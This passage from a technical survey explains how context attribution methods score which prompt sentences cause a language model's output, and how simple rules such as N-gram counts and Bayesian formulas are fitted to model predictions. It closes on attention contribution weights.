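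In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. Two sentences seemed to be mainly responsible for the response. When sentences were deleted at random, the log-odds of the response fell into four clusters, depending on which of the two remained. Deleting both had about the same effect as the sum of their separate effects, so a linear model works well in such a case. Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain that the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

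The same regression can estimate Shapley values if we weight the runs differently, a method called Kernel SHAP. A run that keeps m of the d sentences gets the weight (d − 1) / [C(d, m) · m · (d − m)], where C(d, m) is the number of ways to choose m sentences from d. ContextCite weights all runs equally, and the difference matters when a context repeats a fact many times. The next table extends the museum example to more copies, assuming that any single copy is enough to raise the log-probability from −4 to −1. For simplicity, the linear fit uses log-probabilities, every possible ablation and no penalty.

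| Copies of the fact | Leave-one-out | Shapley value of each copy | Equally weighted linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.006 |

In the linear fit, a copy's weight is its average effect over all combinations of the other copies. With ten copies, each one has an effect only when the other nine are missing, which is one of 512 combinations. A set of 32 random ablations would probably never delete all ten copies, so ContextCite could assign the fact almost no weight even though the response depends on it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also expect that a linear surrogate may fail when many sentences contain the same information.

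Deleting a sentence can change the meaning of the ones that remain. Consider "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "he" refers to John instead of Charlie.

### Two ways to check the scores

The top-k log-probability drop measures what happens when we delete the k sentences with the highest scores:

top-k drop = log p(response | full context) − log p(response | context without the top k)

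A larger drop means that the method has found more influential sentences. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests how well the sentence scores predict the effects of many different deletions. We delete new random sets of sentences, add up the scores of the sentences that remain after each deletion, and rank the deletions by this sum. LDS is the correlation between this ranking and the ranking by the response's actual probability.

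Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two sets of questions and one set of news summaries. With 32 ablations, it matched or outperformed leave-one-out, gradients, attention weights and similarity of meaning. Attention weights did nearly as well as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini, so they aren't a reliable substitute for deleting text.

The top-k drop can fail to reveal the redundancy problem when k is small. Suppose the museum article has a third sentence, C, and deleting it lowers the log-probability by 0.1. Leave-one-out ranks C first, and the top-1 drop supports this ranking because no other single deletion lowers the log-probability more. The mistake shows up only at k = 2, where deleting C and one copy lowers the log-probability by about 0.1 but deleting both copies lowers it by 3. The top-k drop also doesn't depend on the size of the scores or the order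 of the sentences below the top k.

LDS uses all the scores but compares only ranks. In the example with two sentences, the Shapley values add up to 0, 1.5, 1.5 and 3 for the four rows of the table, and the actual log-probabilities are −4, −1, −1 and −1. The rank correlation is 0.82, even though the scores wrongly predict that deleting one copy lowers the log-probability by 1.5. Random ablations also remove about half of the context, so a high LDS doesn't guarantee good predictions for small edits to the full text.

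*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) points out that each measure also favours methods that resemble it. The top-1 drop is close to what leave-one-out calculates, and LDS is close to what ContextCite fits. In the paper's tests of Qwen3-8B on questions about Wikipedia articles, AttriBoT, which approximates leave-one-out, had a much larger top-1 drop than ContextCite (99.8 against 61.7), but ContextCite had a slightly higher LDS (0.96 against 0.94).

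### Passages that support an answer and passages that cause it

A passage supports an answer if a reader could conclude from the passage that the answer is right. Here, a passage causes an answer if the model would have been less likely to give that answer without the passage. Researchers call attribution based on support corroborative and attribution based on cause contributive. A citation in a chatbot's reply is normally meant to show support, while the scores in this section are meant to measure cause.

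Cohen-Wang and colleagues found an example of cause without support while testing whether ContextCite could detect strings of characters inserted into Wikipedia articles to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise them. In an article about Tupper Lake, New York, ContextCite attributed the refusal mainly to an ordinary sentence about a Vietnam War protester who had set himself on fire. The model refused even without the inserted string. The sentence seems to have triggered the refusal, though it doesn't support it.

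A sentence in the context can similarly cause a false statement that it doesn't support. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used this to look for errors. They found the sentences with the highest scores for an answer, gave Llama-3-8B only those, and asked whether the answer followed from them. The model's responses separated right answers from wrong ones better than when it was given the whole context.

A passage can state the right answer but have an attribution score near zero because the model would have given that answer anyway. So a low score may mean that the passage is irrelevant, that another passage repeats it, or that a learned association is enough to produce the answer. Running the model with no context helps identify the last case, since the response should remain nearly as probable.

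### When the model can already answer the question

Trinh and colleagues tested how attribution changes when training teaches a model information that also appears in its context. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and two Qwen3 models on cybersecurity documents. On multiple-choice questions answered without context, Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 42.2% to 76.6%, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 53.8% to 96.8%.

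They then put together 1,987 questions with six passages each. Three passages came from the documents used for fine-tuning and three came from documents the models had not seen in fine-tuning. GPT-4o joined the passages into one continuous text. The researchers applied four attribution methods to each model before and after fine-tuning:

- ContextCite fits a linear surrogate to random ablations.
- AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out scores.
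- TracLLM repeatedly splits the context in half and keeps the most promising pieces, which it scores both by deleting them and by presenting them alone.
- TokenShapley compares the model's internal states for the response with those for the context.

The table compares each method's rankings of the passages before and after fine-tuning. The measure of agreement, rank-biased overlap, runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top of each ranking.

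| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Two random rankings of six passages would score about 0.3 on average, so some of these values are barely better than chance. Fine-tuning may not explain all of the disagreement, because some methods sample at random and could rank the passages differently if run again on the same model. But the scores themselves also fell after fine-tuning for the three methods that use log-probabilities. TokenShapley's scores changed only slightly.

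Trinh and colleagues treat the changed rankings as a failure, because a passage that helps answer a question should keep its importance when the model has also learned the information. That is reasonable if the score is meant to measure support, which depends only on the passage and the answer. But if the score measures cause, it should fall when the model no longer needs the passage. In that case, the methods may be working correctly, and the mistake would be to discard a passage as irrelevant because its score is low. The top-k drop and LDS wouldn't reveal this mistake, since the low score correctly predicts that deleting the passage will have little effect.

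The researchers also tested whether the scores could distinguish passages used in fine-tuning from unseen ones. They adapted each method to label passages with relatively low scores as already learned. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the test used only questions that the fine-tuned model could answer without any context. The model didn't need the unseen passages either, so there was little reason to expect higher scores for them. The result does confirm that one can't tell from a low score where the model got its information.

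To test support more directly, Trinh and colleagues measured how the selected passages affected the models' accuracy before fine-tuning. For Qwen3-32B, the three passages that TracLLM ranked highest raised accuracy as much as all six did. Removing those three lost only 44% of the gain, presumably because the other three contained much of the same information.

### Text the model has already generated

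The redundancy problem also arises when a model repeats information from the prompt, because generated text becomes part of the context and can hide the prompt's influence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a context that mentions someone born in 1990 and the response "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." If we attribute the second sentence, deleting the birth year from the original text may have almost no effect, because the first sentence of the response still contains it.

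Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address this with a method called CAGE, which includes the generated text in the attribution:

1. For each generated sentence, score all the text before it, including earlier generated sentences. Any basic attribution method will do.
2. Set negative scores to zero and divide the rest by their total, so that the scores for each generated sentence add up to 1.
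3. Treat each score as the strength of a link from an earlier sentence to a later one. Multiply the strengths along every path from a prompt sentence to the output, and add up the paths.

Suppose the prompt contains "Ana was born in 1990" (P1) and "It is now the end of 2024" (P2). The model writes "Ana was born in 1990" (G1) and then "She is 34" (G2). The direct scores in this example are invented.

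| | P1 | P2 | G1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct influence on G1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| Direct influence on G2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Influence on G2, including paths through G1 | 0.64 | 0.36 | – |

From the direct scores alone, P2 seems three times as important to the answer as P1. CAGE adds the path through G1, which raises P1's score to 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64. For longer responses, if the matrix A contains all the direct scores, the total influence is A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. The sum has finitely many nonzero terms because a sentence can influence only later ones.

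Walker and Ewetz combined CAGE with five basic methods and tested it on four Llama and Qwen models. One test used mathematics problems padded with irrelevant sentences and measured the share of relevant sentences whose credit was within 50% of an equal share. CAGE improved this measure in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. But the measure rewards spreading credit evenly over the sentences a solution requires, so it mainly tests support.

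Their deletion test is better evidence about cause. They removed the prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the probability of the output fell. On the mathematics problems, the probability fell faster with CAGE in all 40 comparisons, with an average improvement of 16%.

The second step makes the scores of the prompt sentences always add up to 1, even if the model could have answered without any of them. Setting negative scores to zero also hides text that made the output less likely. Multiplying the links assumes that a generated sentence passes on all its influences in the same proportions. If G1 contained a name from one prompt sentence and a year from another, both prompt sentences would get credit for an answer that needed only the year. Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as an abstraction, not the model's internal computation, so it differs from attribution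 graphs over internal features.

### Reducing the number of runs

With 32 ablations, ContextCite takes about 32 times as much computation as generating the response. The runs can happen in parallel, and the same runs work for attributing every sentence of the response. This may still be too much computation for long documents, or too expensive with a commercial model that charges for each call.

One way to save runs is to choose each ablation based on earlier results. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) treats this choice as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler who has to find the best slot machines while playing them. Its method, CAMAB, maintains a probability distribution over the possible weights of each sentence. Before every run, it draws one set of weights from the distribution and includes only the sentences whose weight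 is positive. It then updates the distribution with the new log-probability. Sentences that seem important are included in more and more runs, but uncertain ones are still included sometimes.

The table shows the top-1 drop for Llama-3.1-8B after 40 runs.

| Dataset | CAMAB | SHAP | ContextCite | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions about several documents) | 0.521 | 0.475 | 0.429 | 0.024 |
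| CNN/DailyMail (news summaries) | 0.400 | 0.398 | 0.358 | 0.073 |
| TyDi QA (questions about Wikipedia) | 0.596 | 0.596 | 0.429 | 0.069 |

Pan and colleagues report using up to 30% fewer runs. In their tests, SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, did better than ContextCite on all three datasets. Cohen-Wang and colleagues, however, found that ContextCite's equal weighting worked better than Kernel SHAP, especially with few runs. The two groups used different models and implementations, so which method does better probably depends on the set-up.

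On 200 HotpotQA questions for which people had marked the supporting sentences, CAMAB's top-ranked sentence was one of those marked 78% of the time, compared with 68% for SHAP. The marks record which sentences people judged to support the answer, so they are indirect evidence of which sentences caused the model's output. Pan and colleagues warn that CAMAB's search can settle on a poor solution. The search may also have particular difficulty with repeated facts, because it favours combinations of sentences that keep the response probable and so will seldom delete every copy of a fact.

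Leave-one-out normally requires one run for each part of a prompt. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) instead estimate all the leave-one-out scores together, with a mathematical guarantee. Regardless of prompt length, their method needs a number of evaluations proportional to √log(1/ε) / ε, where ε sets the size of the error. They also prove that, up to a constant factor, no method with the same kind of access to the model can use fewer evaluations.

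The method makes deletion gradual by reducing how much the model can attend to each part, as with the degrees a and b in the museum example. This turns the log-probability into a smooth function that we can write as a Taylor series. The gradient gives the first-order term for all parts at once. To estimate the higher-order terms, the method measures how the gradient changes in random directions, and each measurement provides information about every part. It then computes exactly the scores whose estimates are least certain.

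The guarantee depends on an assumption called stability. Let T_r be the array of all the coefficients of order r in the series, and ‖T_r‖ the square root of the sum of their squares. Stability requires

‖T_r‖ ≤ α(B) / B^r

for every positive B and every order r, where α(B) is a bound that depends on the model and the prompt. The coefficients must therefore shrink quickly as the order increases. With a chosen level of confidence, the error of every score is then at most ε·α(4). If small reductions in attention can change the output abruptly, α(4) may be so large that the guarantee says little.

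The constants in the proof are also large. For ε = 1/16 and 99% confidence, they give about 19,500 evaluations, so the proof doesn't guarantee any reduction in evaluations for prompts with fewer parts than that. The method may need far fewer in practice, since such constants are often larger than necessary. But each evaluation takes more compute than an ordinary run, and the method requires access to the model's internals.

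Liaw and colleagues tried the method on Llama-3.2-1B with a prompt of 12 short passages, one of which contained the answer. They computed that passage's score exactly and estimated the other 11 scores, using eight random directions in each trial. The estimated size of the coefficients fell over the first four orders, which is consistent with stability. They present the experiment as a proof of concept and note that 12 direct runs might have been faster.

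Even perfect leave-one-out scores would be zero for both museum sentences. But the method lets users choose how to group tokens into parts, so someone who noticed that the two sentences state the same fact could delete them together and find the drop of 3.

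## Fitting simple rules to a model's predictions

Attribution scores show which parts of a context affected an output, but they don't predict what the model will do with a new context. That requires a rule, which is a formula that takes a context and returns a next-token distribution. If a one-line formula gives nearly the same distributions as a model with millions of parameters on a set of contexts, it compactly describes how the model uses those contexts.

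Some rules use counts of what followed similar wording in the training data. Others combine evidence in the prompt, such as a list of coin flips.

### Rules made from counts in the training data

Nguyen builds rules from N-grams, which are sequences of N tokens. To make a rule, we take up to seven tokens from the end of the context, and keep each one, drop it, or replace it with a wildcard that matches any token. We then look up the resulting pattern α in the training data and count the tokens that come next. The rule's probability for a token t is

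R(t) = (number of times t follows α) / (number of times any token follows α)

Keeping every word of the context "the tired dog" gives a pattern that matches only that phrase, and dropping "tired" gives "the dog". Replacing "tired" with a wildcard gives "the * dog", which also matches "the brown dog" and "the hungry dog". Suppose "the * dog" occurs 200 times in the training data, followed by "slept" 100 times, "barked" 60 times and "ran" 40 times. The wildcard rule gives these words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

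Nguyen compares a rule's distribution R with the model's distribution p using the variational distance:

d = ½ Σ |p(t) − R(t)|

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no token in common. If the model gives the three words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the distance is ½ × (0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1, which means the two distributions put a tenth of the probability on different words. The table adds invented counts for the other two patterns.

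| Pattern | Occurrences | slept | barked | ran | Distance from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the tired dog | 4 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| the dog | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| the * dog | 200 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Of the three rules, the wildcard rule comes closest to the model's prediction, so Nguyen uses it to describe that prediction. Nguyen chooses the closest rule separately at each position in a text. In one story, the closest rule after "Roxy loved to" matched a full stop, any token, and then "loved to". The wildcard replaced Roxy's name, and both the rule and the model ranked "play" first.

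### How well the rules fit

Nguyen trained the models for this study, which made it possible to count everything in their training data. The main model has 160 million parameters and was trained on TinyStories, 480 million tokens of children's stories written by GPT-4. Another has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 4.4 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

On new text of the same kind, the closest rule and the model ranked the same token first 79% of the time for the stories and 68% for Wikipedia. For these figures, Nguyen chose the rule whose largest difference from the model on any single token was smallest. Choosing by variational distance instead gives 78% and 65%. The two models ranked the actual next token first less often, 70% and 55% of the time.

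Agreement on the top prediction does not measure how well a rule matches the rest of the model's distribution. The average variational distance between the model and the closest rule was 0.27 for the stories and 0.39 for Wikipedia, so on Wikipedia almost two fifths of the rule's probability would have to move, on average, to match the model.

Nguyen also found that a prediction is easier to fit if it changes little when the model is retrained. Nguyen compared the predictions of five models, trained on the same stories in different orders, for about 6,000 seven-token contexts. When the five models gave similar predictions, one rule usually gave a prediction close to all of theirs, even if the context was rare in the training data.

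Part of this follows from arithmetic. If a rule is within 0.1 of each of two models, the models are within 0.2 of each other, so no single rule can closely fit models that disagree strongly. But agreement between the models was also usually enough for a good fit, which is informative because the five models could have agreed on predictions that no count of short sequences reproduces.

These results come from small models and may not hold for current ones. The fit hardly changed between 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, but Nguyen thinks the best models do much more than match short sequences, for example when they write a rhyming thirty-line poem. Since then, researchers have fitted explicit rules to models with up to 70 billion parameters, but these rules describe how models use evidence in the prompt, which Nguyen's rules don't cover.

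### Choosing the rule after seeing the prediction

Nguyen picks the closest rule after seeing the model's prediction. The old rules remain available when new ones are added, so adding rules can never increase the smallest distance. The table shows how the fit improves as the set grows, with rules chosen by variational distance.

| Rules available | Number of rules | Agreement, stories | Agreement, Wikipedia | Average distance, stories |
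|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed rule (back-off) | 1 | 56.7% | 43.9% | 0.466 |
| Keep only the last 0 to 7 tokens | 8 | 65.6% | 52.8% | 0.381 |
| Keep or drop each token | 128 | 71.1% | 58.3% | 0.335 |
| Keep, drop or use a wildcard | 610 | 78.0% | 65.0% | 0.274 |

(Nguyen gives 378 as the size of the largest set, but this seems to be a slip. The same way of counting gives Nguyen's figures for shorter contexts and leads to 610 for seven tokens.)

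Some of the improvement could be luck. If an irrelevant rule has a 5% chance of being within 0.1 of the model's prediction, the chance that at least one of 8 independent irrelevant rules is that close is 34%. With 128 such rules, it is 99.9%. Nguyen's rules overlap a great deal, so the effect must be smaller for them, but we can't tell from the table how much smaller.

Nguyen discusses an extreme version of this problem, a set with one rule for every token in the vocabulary, each giving its token a probability of 1. Such a set would always match the model's first choice, but its rules would be at least 0.5 away from any model that splits its probability evenly between two tokens. Nguyen therefore takes the falling distances in the last column as evidence that the larger sets really fit better. The distances rule out the extreme case, but adding 482 arbitrary distributions to the set of 128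 would probably also lower the average distance somewhat.

One way to measure the effect of luck is to take the 610 distributions computed for one context and pick the one closest to the model's prediction for a different context. If these mismatched rules agreed with the model 50% of the time, the 78% agreement would be much less impressive than if they agreed 20% of the time.

The 610 rules can also be compared with back-off, in the first row of the table, which doesn't depend on the model's prediction. Back-off finds the longest sequence of up to seven tokens at the end of the context that also occurs in the training data, and predicts from the counts of what follows it there. On both the stories and Wikipedia, it agreed with the model about 21 percentage points less often than the closest of the 610 rules did. The difference comes from having more rules and choosing among them after seeing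 the model's prediction.

To find out how much of that gap is predictable, we would need a held-out rule selector, which picks a rule from the context alone:

1. Divide the texts into two halves. For each position in the first half, record the closest rule and some facts that are available without running the model, such as how often each pattern occurs in the training data and how evenly its counts are spread.
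2. Train a small classifier to predict the closest rule from these facts.
3. Without changing the classifier, use it to choose a rule for each position in the second half.
4. Run the model on the second half and measure its agreement with the chosen rules.

If a selector reached 75% on the stories, that would show that the choice of rule is mostly predictable. At 58%, it would be hardly better than back-off. The selector has to be simple, because otherwise we would be describing one neural network with another.

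### Coin flips and Bayes' rule

A prompt can also contain evidence about something the model couldn't have learned in training, such as the bias of a particular coin. For coin flips, there is a standard formula for combining the evidence. Start with a count h for heads and a count t for tails, and add 1 to the matching count after each flip. The predicted probability of heads is

P(heads) = h / (h + t)

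Bayes' rule gives this result if the starting counts represent our prior, meaning our beliefs before the first flip. Starting with h = t = 1 treats every possible bias as equally likely.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, compared this formula with models such as Llama-3.1-8B. They also tried a version that gives older flips less weight by multiplying both counts by a discount γ before adding each new flip. Starting from h = t = 1, the plain formula gives a probability of heads of 3/5 = 0.60 after two heads followed by a tail. With γ = 0.5, the final counts are h = 0.875 and t = 1.125, so the probability is 0.44.

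In one test, the first 50 flips came from a coin that lands on heads 75% of the time and the next 50 from a coin that lands on heads 25% of the time. The plain formula gave a curve of roughly the right shape, but a discount γ below 1 fitted much better, in some cases almost perfectly. Gupta and colleagues fitted γ separately to each model. Choosing γ after seeing a model's predictions can't make the fit worse, and the same is true of adding more rules to choose from, but one number per model allows much less freedom than one rule per token.

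All the models gave heads a higher probability than tails before the prompt included any flips. Models without instruction training generally gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80% even if the prompt stated a different bias, although their predictions did adjust to examples of flips. Gupta and colleagues ask whether the models' predictions behave in a Bayesian way, without claiming that the models are explicitly Bayesian.

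*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) later reported a pattern that the discount can't explain. Seven Llama and Qwen models were given 100 flips of a coin with a fixed bias. The smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger models' estimates often went further towards 0% or 100% than the plain formula's. The discount makes the formula's estimate fluctuate more, but for a coin that lands on heads 75% of the time, the estimate still averages 75% in the long run. To describe a lasting overshoot, the formula would need another term that exaggerates the difference from 50%.

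The two studies also presented the flips differently. Gupta and colleagues wrote them out in a sentence, while Samanta and colleagues sent one flip per turn of a conversation. When Samanta and colleagues put the whole sequence into a single prompt instead, some of the smaller models gave visibly different curves. So a formula fitted to a model's predictions in one format may not describe its predictions in another.

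### Testing a predictor on unseen conditions

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) fitted a predictor in some conditions and tested it in others. The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on artificial tasks, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. In one task, each training sequence was a series of coloured balls drawn from one of D urns, each put back after it was drawn. Each urn had its own mixture of colours, and the model had to predict the next ball's colour without being told which urn the balls came from.

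There are two natural ways to make this prediction. The memorising predictor M assumes that the balls come from one of the D training urns, and weights each urn by how well it fits the balls so far:

M(red) = Σ P(urn | balls so far) × (share of red in that urn)

The generalising predictor G assumes that any mixture of colours is possible:

G(red) = (red balls so far + 1) / (balls so far + number of colours)

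Suppose there are two colours and two training urns, one 90% red and the other 10% red. After two red balls, the first urn has a probability of 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.988, so M gives red a probability of 0.89. G gives it (2 + 1) / (2 + 2) = 0.75.

Wurgaft and colleagues describe the transformer's prediction as a weighted average of the two:

prediction = w × M + (1 − w) × G, where w = 1 / (1 + e^(−η))

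The weight depends on η, which they calculate from the number of training steps N and the number of urns D:

η = c × N^(1−a) × (L_G − L_M) − ln 2 × (K_M^b − K_G^b)

L_G and L_M are the two predictors' average losses on the training data. K_G and K_M measure their complexity, estimated by compressing the code and data each predictor needs. The numbers a, b and c have to be fitted. If η is 1, w is 0.73 and the predicted probability of red in the example is 0.85.

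The memorising predictor, M, usually has the lower loss on the training data, but it is more complex because it has to store every urn. Early in training, the complexity term favours G. As N grows, the difference in loss counts for more, which increasingly favours M. This shift takes longer when there are more urns.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a, b and c to the transformers' predictions for some combinations of N and D, then tested the formula on others. They report an almost perfect match in both cases. For the urns, the average rank correlation between the formula's predictions and the transformers' was 0.97. In a second task, in which the model had to work out a linear equation from examples, the average R² was 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit.

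Unlike Nguyen's choice of rule, the weight w follows from N and D, which we know before running the model on any test sequence, so the model's predictions on those sequences could show that the formula is wrong. The formula also partly explains why the model changes from one predictor to the other. However, Wurgaft and colleagues tested it mainly on sequences from the training tasks, and in settings where two predictors were enough. Also, nobody could list all the "urns" in the training data of a large language model.

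The example also shows that "Bayesian" is an incomplete description. M and G both follow Bayes' rule, but they start from different priors and give different answers. A credible test has to fix the prior before looking at the model's predictions, because choosing it afterward can make many different patterns look Bayesian.

Researchers can compare a model with an exact Bayesian predictor when they generate the training data themselves. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) does this for a trained transformer on 1,000 test prompts and reports an average gap below 0.01. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) also specifies the whole prior, and measures the losses of the transformer and the Bayesian predictor on the same sequences.

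For an existing language model, researchers have to estimate the prior from its behaviour. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) did this for the instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B. They gave it up to 128 example answers from a persona, such as someone who believes that life has no meaning, and then asked whether it would make statements typical of that persona. They also used activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal state to push its answers in a chosen direction.

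Their formula is Bayes' rule written in log-odds. If c is the persona, c′ is its absence and x is the set of examples, then

log [P(c | x) / P(c′ | x)] = log [P(c) / P(c′)] + log [P(x | c) / P(x | c′)]

The first term on the right is the prior, which steering changes by an amount that depends on the steering strength. The second term is the evidence from the examples, which grows more slowly than the number of examples. The probability of an answer that fits the persona therefore follows an S-shaped curve, changing slowly at first, then quickly, and then leveling off.

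The formula's predictions for held-out data correlated with the model's probabilities at 0.98, averaged over five sets of statements. The held-out data differed in steering strength, so this is good evidence that the formula can fill in results for untried strengths. It is weaker evidence about new personas, because Bigelow and colleagues fitted the curves to the same personas they tested.

### A rule over categories

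Nguyen suggested that rules for more capable models might use categories of words instead of particular words. *Stochastic Chameleons* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a rule for errors caused by irrelevant text. Llama-3-8B completed "The original language of A Secret was" with "French", but completed it with "Japanese" when "Honda Civic, produced by Honda" was put in front.

Contextual entrainment can't directly explain this, because the word "Japanese" isn't in the prompt. According to Cheng and colleagues, the model combines the class of answer the question requires (a language) with a feature of something in the added text (Honda's country). They call this class-based misgeneralisation. It can also produce a right answer by accident, if the added text points to the correct language.

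The study tested five Llama, Mistral and Pythia models on questions about 39 kinds of facts, with 3,900 irrelevant statements in front of each question. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell only from 47.2% to 43.1%, but 38.3% of its answers changed. To find answers that came from the added text, the study looked for tokens that were among the model's top three predictions with the text but not among its top ten without it. Such a token was the model's top prediction in about a quarter of cases, and in a similar share for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 model.

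Cheng and colleagues then examined 500 of these tokens by hand. They found that 81.6% reflected an identifiable feature of the added text, 84.4% belonged to the right class, and 71.0% met both conditions, so the rule covers most of these cases. If the two conditions were independent, about 69% of the tokens would meet both, so the 71.0% is little evidence about whether they occur together more often than chance.

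The hand check has a problem similar to the one with Nguyen's choice of rules. A person or place has many features, and an annotator who already knows the answer can look for one that matches. A useful control would pair each answer with a statement from another prompt and measure how often annotators still found a connection. If they found one for 40% of the mismatched pairs, the 81.6% would be much weaker evidence.

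Cheng and colleagues also found a strong statistical association between particular statements and the answers that followed them, which makes it very unlikely that the changes were random. But any effect specific to a statement would produce such an association, so this result doesn't show that the model combined a class with a feature.

The rule would be easier to test if we wrote down its predictions before running the model. For questions about a work's original language, the rule could be that the model answers with the main language of the country associated with the added text. This version fits two of the published examples, in which a statement about Toyota changed the answer to "Japanese" and one about an Italian composer changed it to "Italian". We could use it to predict the answers for several hundred new statements. The rule would also need to specify when the added text changes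 the answer, since the original answer often stays ranked first.

### Is "context-directed extrapolation" a description?

Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, offer a much more general account. They argue that language models extrapolate from "priors" acquired in training, and that the context determines which priors they use. They call this context-directed extrapolation. In their example, a model given "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =" answers 12. The usual answer is 11, but the examples in the prompt indicate a different task, in which the answer is one more than the sum.

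To be a description in the sense used so far, this account would have to let us predict the output for a given context, or at least exclude some outputs. The answer 12 fits the account, but 11 would too, since we could say the examples failed to direct the model to the right priors. Even 17 would fit if we called it a hallucination, because Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues explain hallucinations by missing priors or a prompt that doesn't trigger them. Without a separate way to tell which priors a prompt will trigger, no single answer counts against the account.

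It does have some testable consequences for groups of tasks. Models should do worse on tasks that are rare in the training data, even if those tasks are no harder in other respects. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues cite evidence that models are worse at completing repeated sequences of random tokens (a behaviour linked to attention heads called induction heads) when the tokens are rare in the training data. They also cite tests in which GPT-4 solved up to 35.6% of block-stacking puzzles in ordinary wording but almost none when unrelated words replaced the usual ones.

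These results support the general idea that models depend on familiar material. But to predict a new result, we would need a measure of how familiar a task is, and Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues point out that much of the training data is confidential. If we judge a task to be unfamiliar because the model failed at it, the explanation is circular.

The account also doesn't distinguish between rules that disagree. In the urn example, the memorising and generalising predictors both use the context to determine how to apply what the model learned in training, yet one gives red a probability of 0.89 and the other 0.75. All 610 of Nguyen's rules would count as context-directed extrapolation, including the ones that fit a given prediction badly. So it seems better to treat the term as a name for a family of possible descriptions.

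One could turn it into a description by choosing a measure of how common a task is in the training data and writing a formula for how accuracy depends on that measure and on the number of examples in the prompt. One could then fit the formula to some tasks and use it to forecast results on others. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues conclude that the abilities of language models are "predictable", but showing that would require such a forecast.

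## Tracing context through the model's internal computation

A rule can predict a model's output without showing how the start of the prompt affects a token at the end. In a transformer, that effect has to pass through attention heads, so researchers look for the heads that carry it. Attention weights are the easiest evidence to start with, but they can be misleading.

### Attention weights and contributions

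At every token position, an attention head computes three short lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at the current position with the key at that position and at each earlier one. The better the match, the more of that position's value the head copies. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, write the computation as

α_j = exp(q · k_j / √d) / Σ_n exp(q · k_n / √d)

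output = Σ_j α_j v_j

The query q and the key k_j are each lists of d numbers. To get q · k_j, we multiply the numbers in matching positions and add up the results. The first formula is a softmax, so the attention weights α_j add up to 1.

Take an invented head with d = 2 and the two tokens "In Asia". The query at "Asia" is (2, 0).

| Token | Key | q · k / √2 | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value |
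|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In | (1, 0) | 1.41 | 0.80 | (0.5, 0) | (0.4, 0) |
| Asia | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.20 | (0, 10) | (0, 2) |

The output is the sum of the last column, (0.4, 2). "In" gets four times as much attention as "Asia", but nearly all of the output comes from "Asia" because its value is much larger. Cunningham and Muça Cirone measure this with a contribution weight:

contribution of j = α_j × (size of v_j / size of output) × cos θ

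The size of a list is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers, and θ is the angle between the value and the output. The contributions in the example are 0.04 for "In" and 0.96 for "Asia". Contributions always add up to 1, but one is negative if its value points away from the output. An older measure, from *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), multiplies the attention weight by the size of the value and leaves out the angle.

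Large attention weights with small contributions are common in real models. In Llama-3.1-8B, many heads put much of their attention on the first token of the prompt, which adds little to their output. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that in Mistral-7B, commas, articles and newlines at least 65 tokens back receive about a sixth of the attention that doesn't go to sinks. In the heads where most of this attention occurs, it generally added less than control methods that used no attention.

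To test their measure, Cunningham and Muça Cirone set the values of the highest-scoring tokens to zero in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Perplexity rose more when they chose the tokens by contribution than by attention weight. They left the sinks out of this test because deleting them does disproportionate damage. The model may therefore still need a token whose contribution is small. Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that sinks cancel weak signals from other tokens.

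A contribution weight also covers only one layer's output, which later layers may amplify or cancel. To find out whether a head affects the answer, researchers have to change the head's output and check whether the answer changes.

### Activation patching

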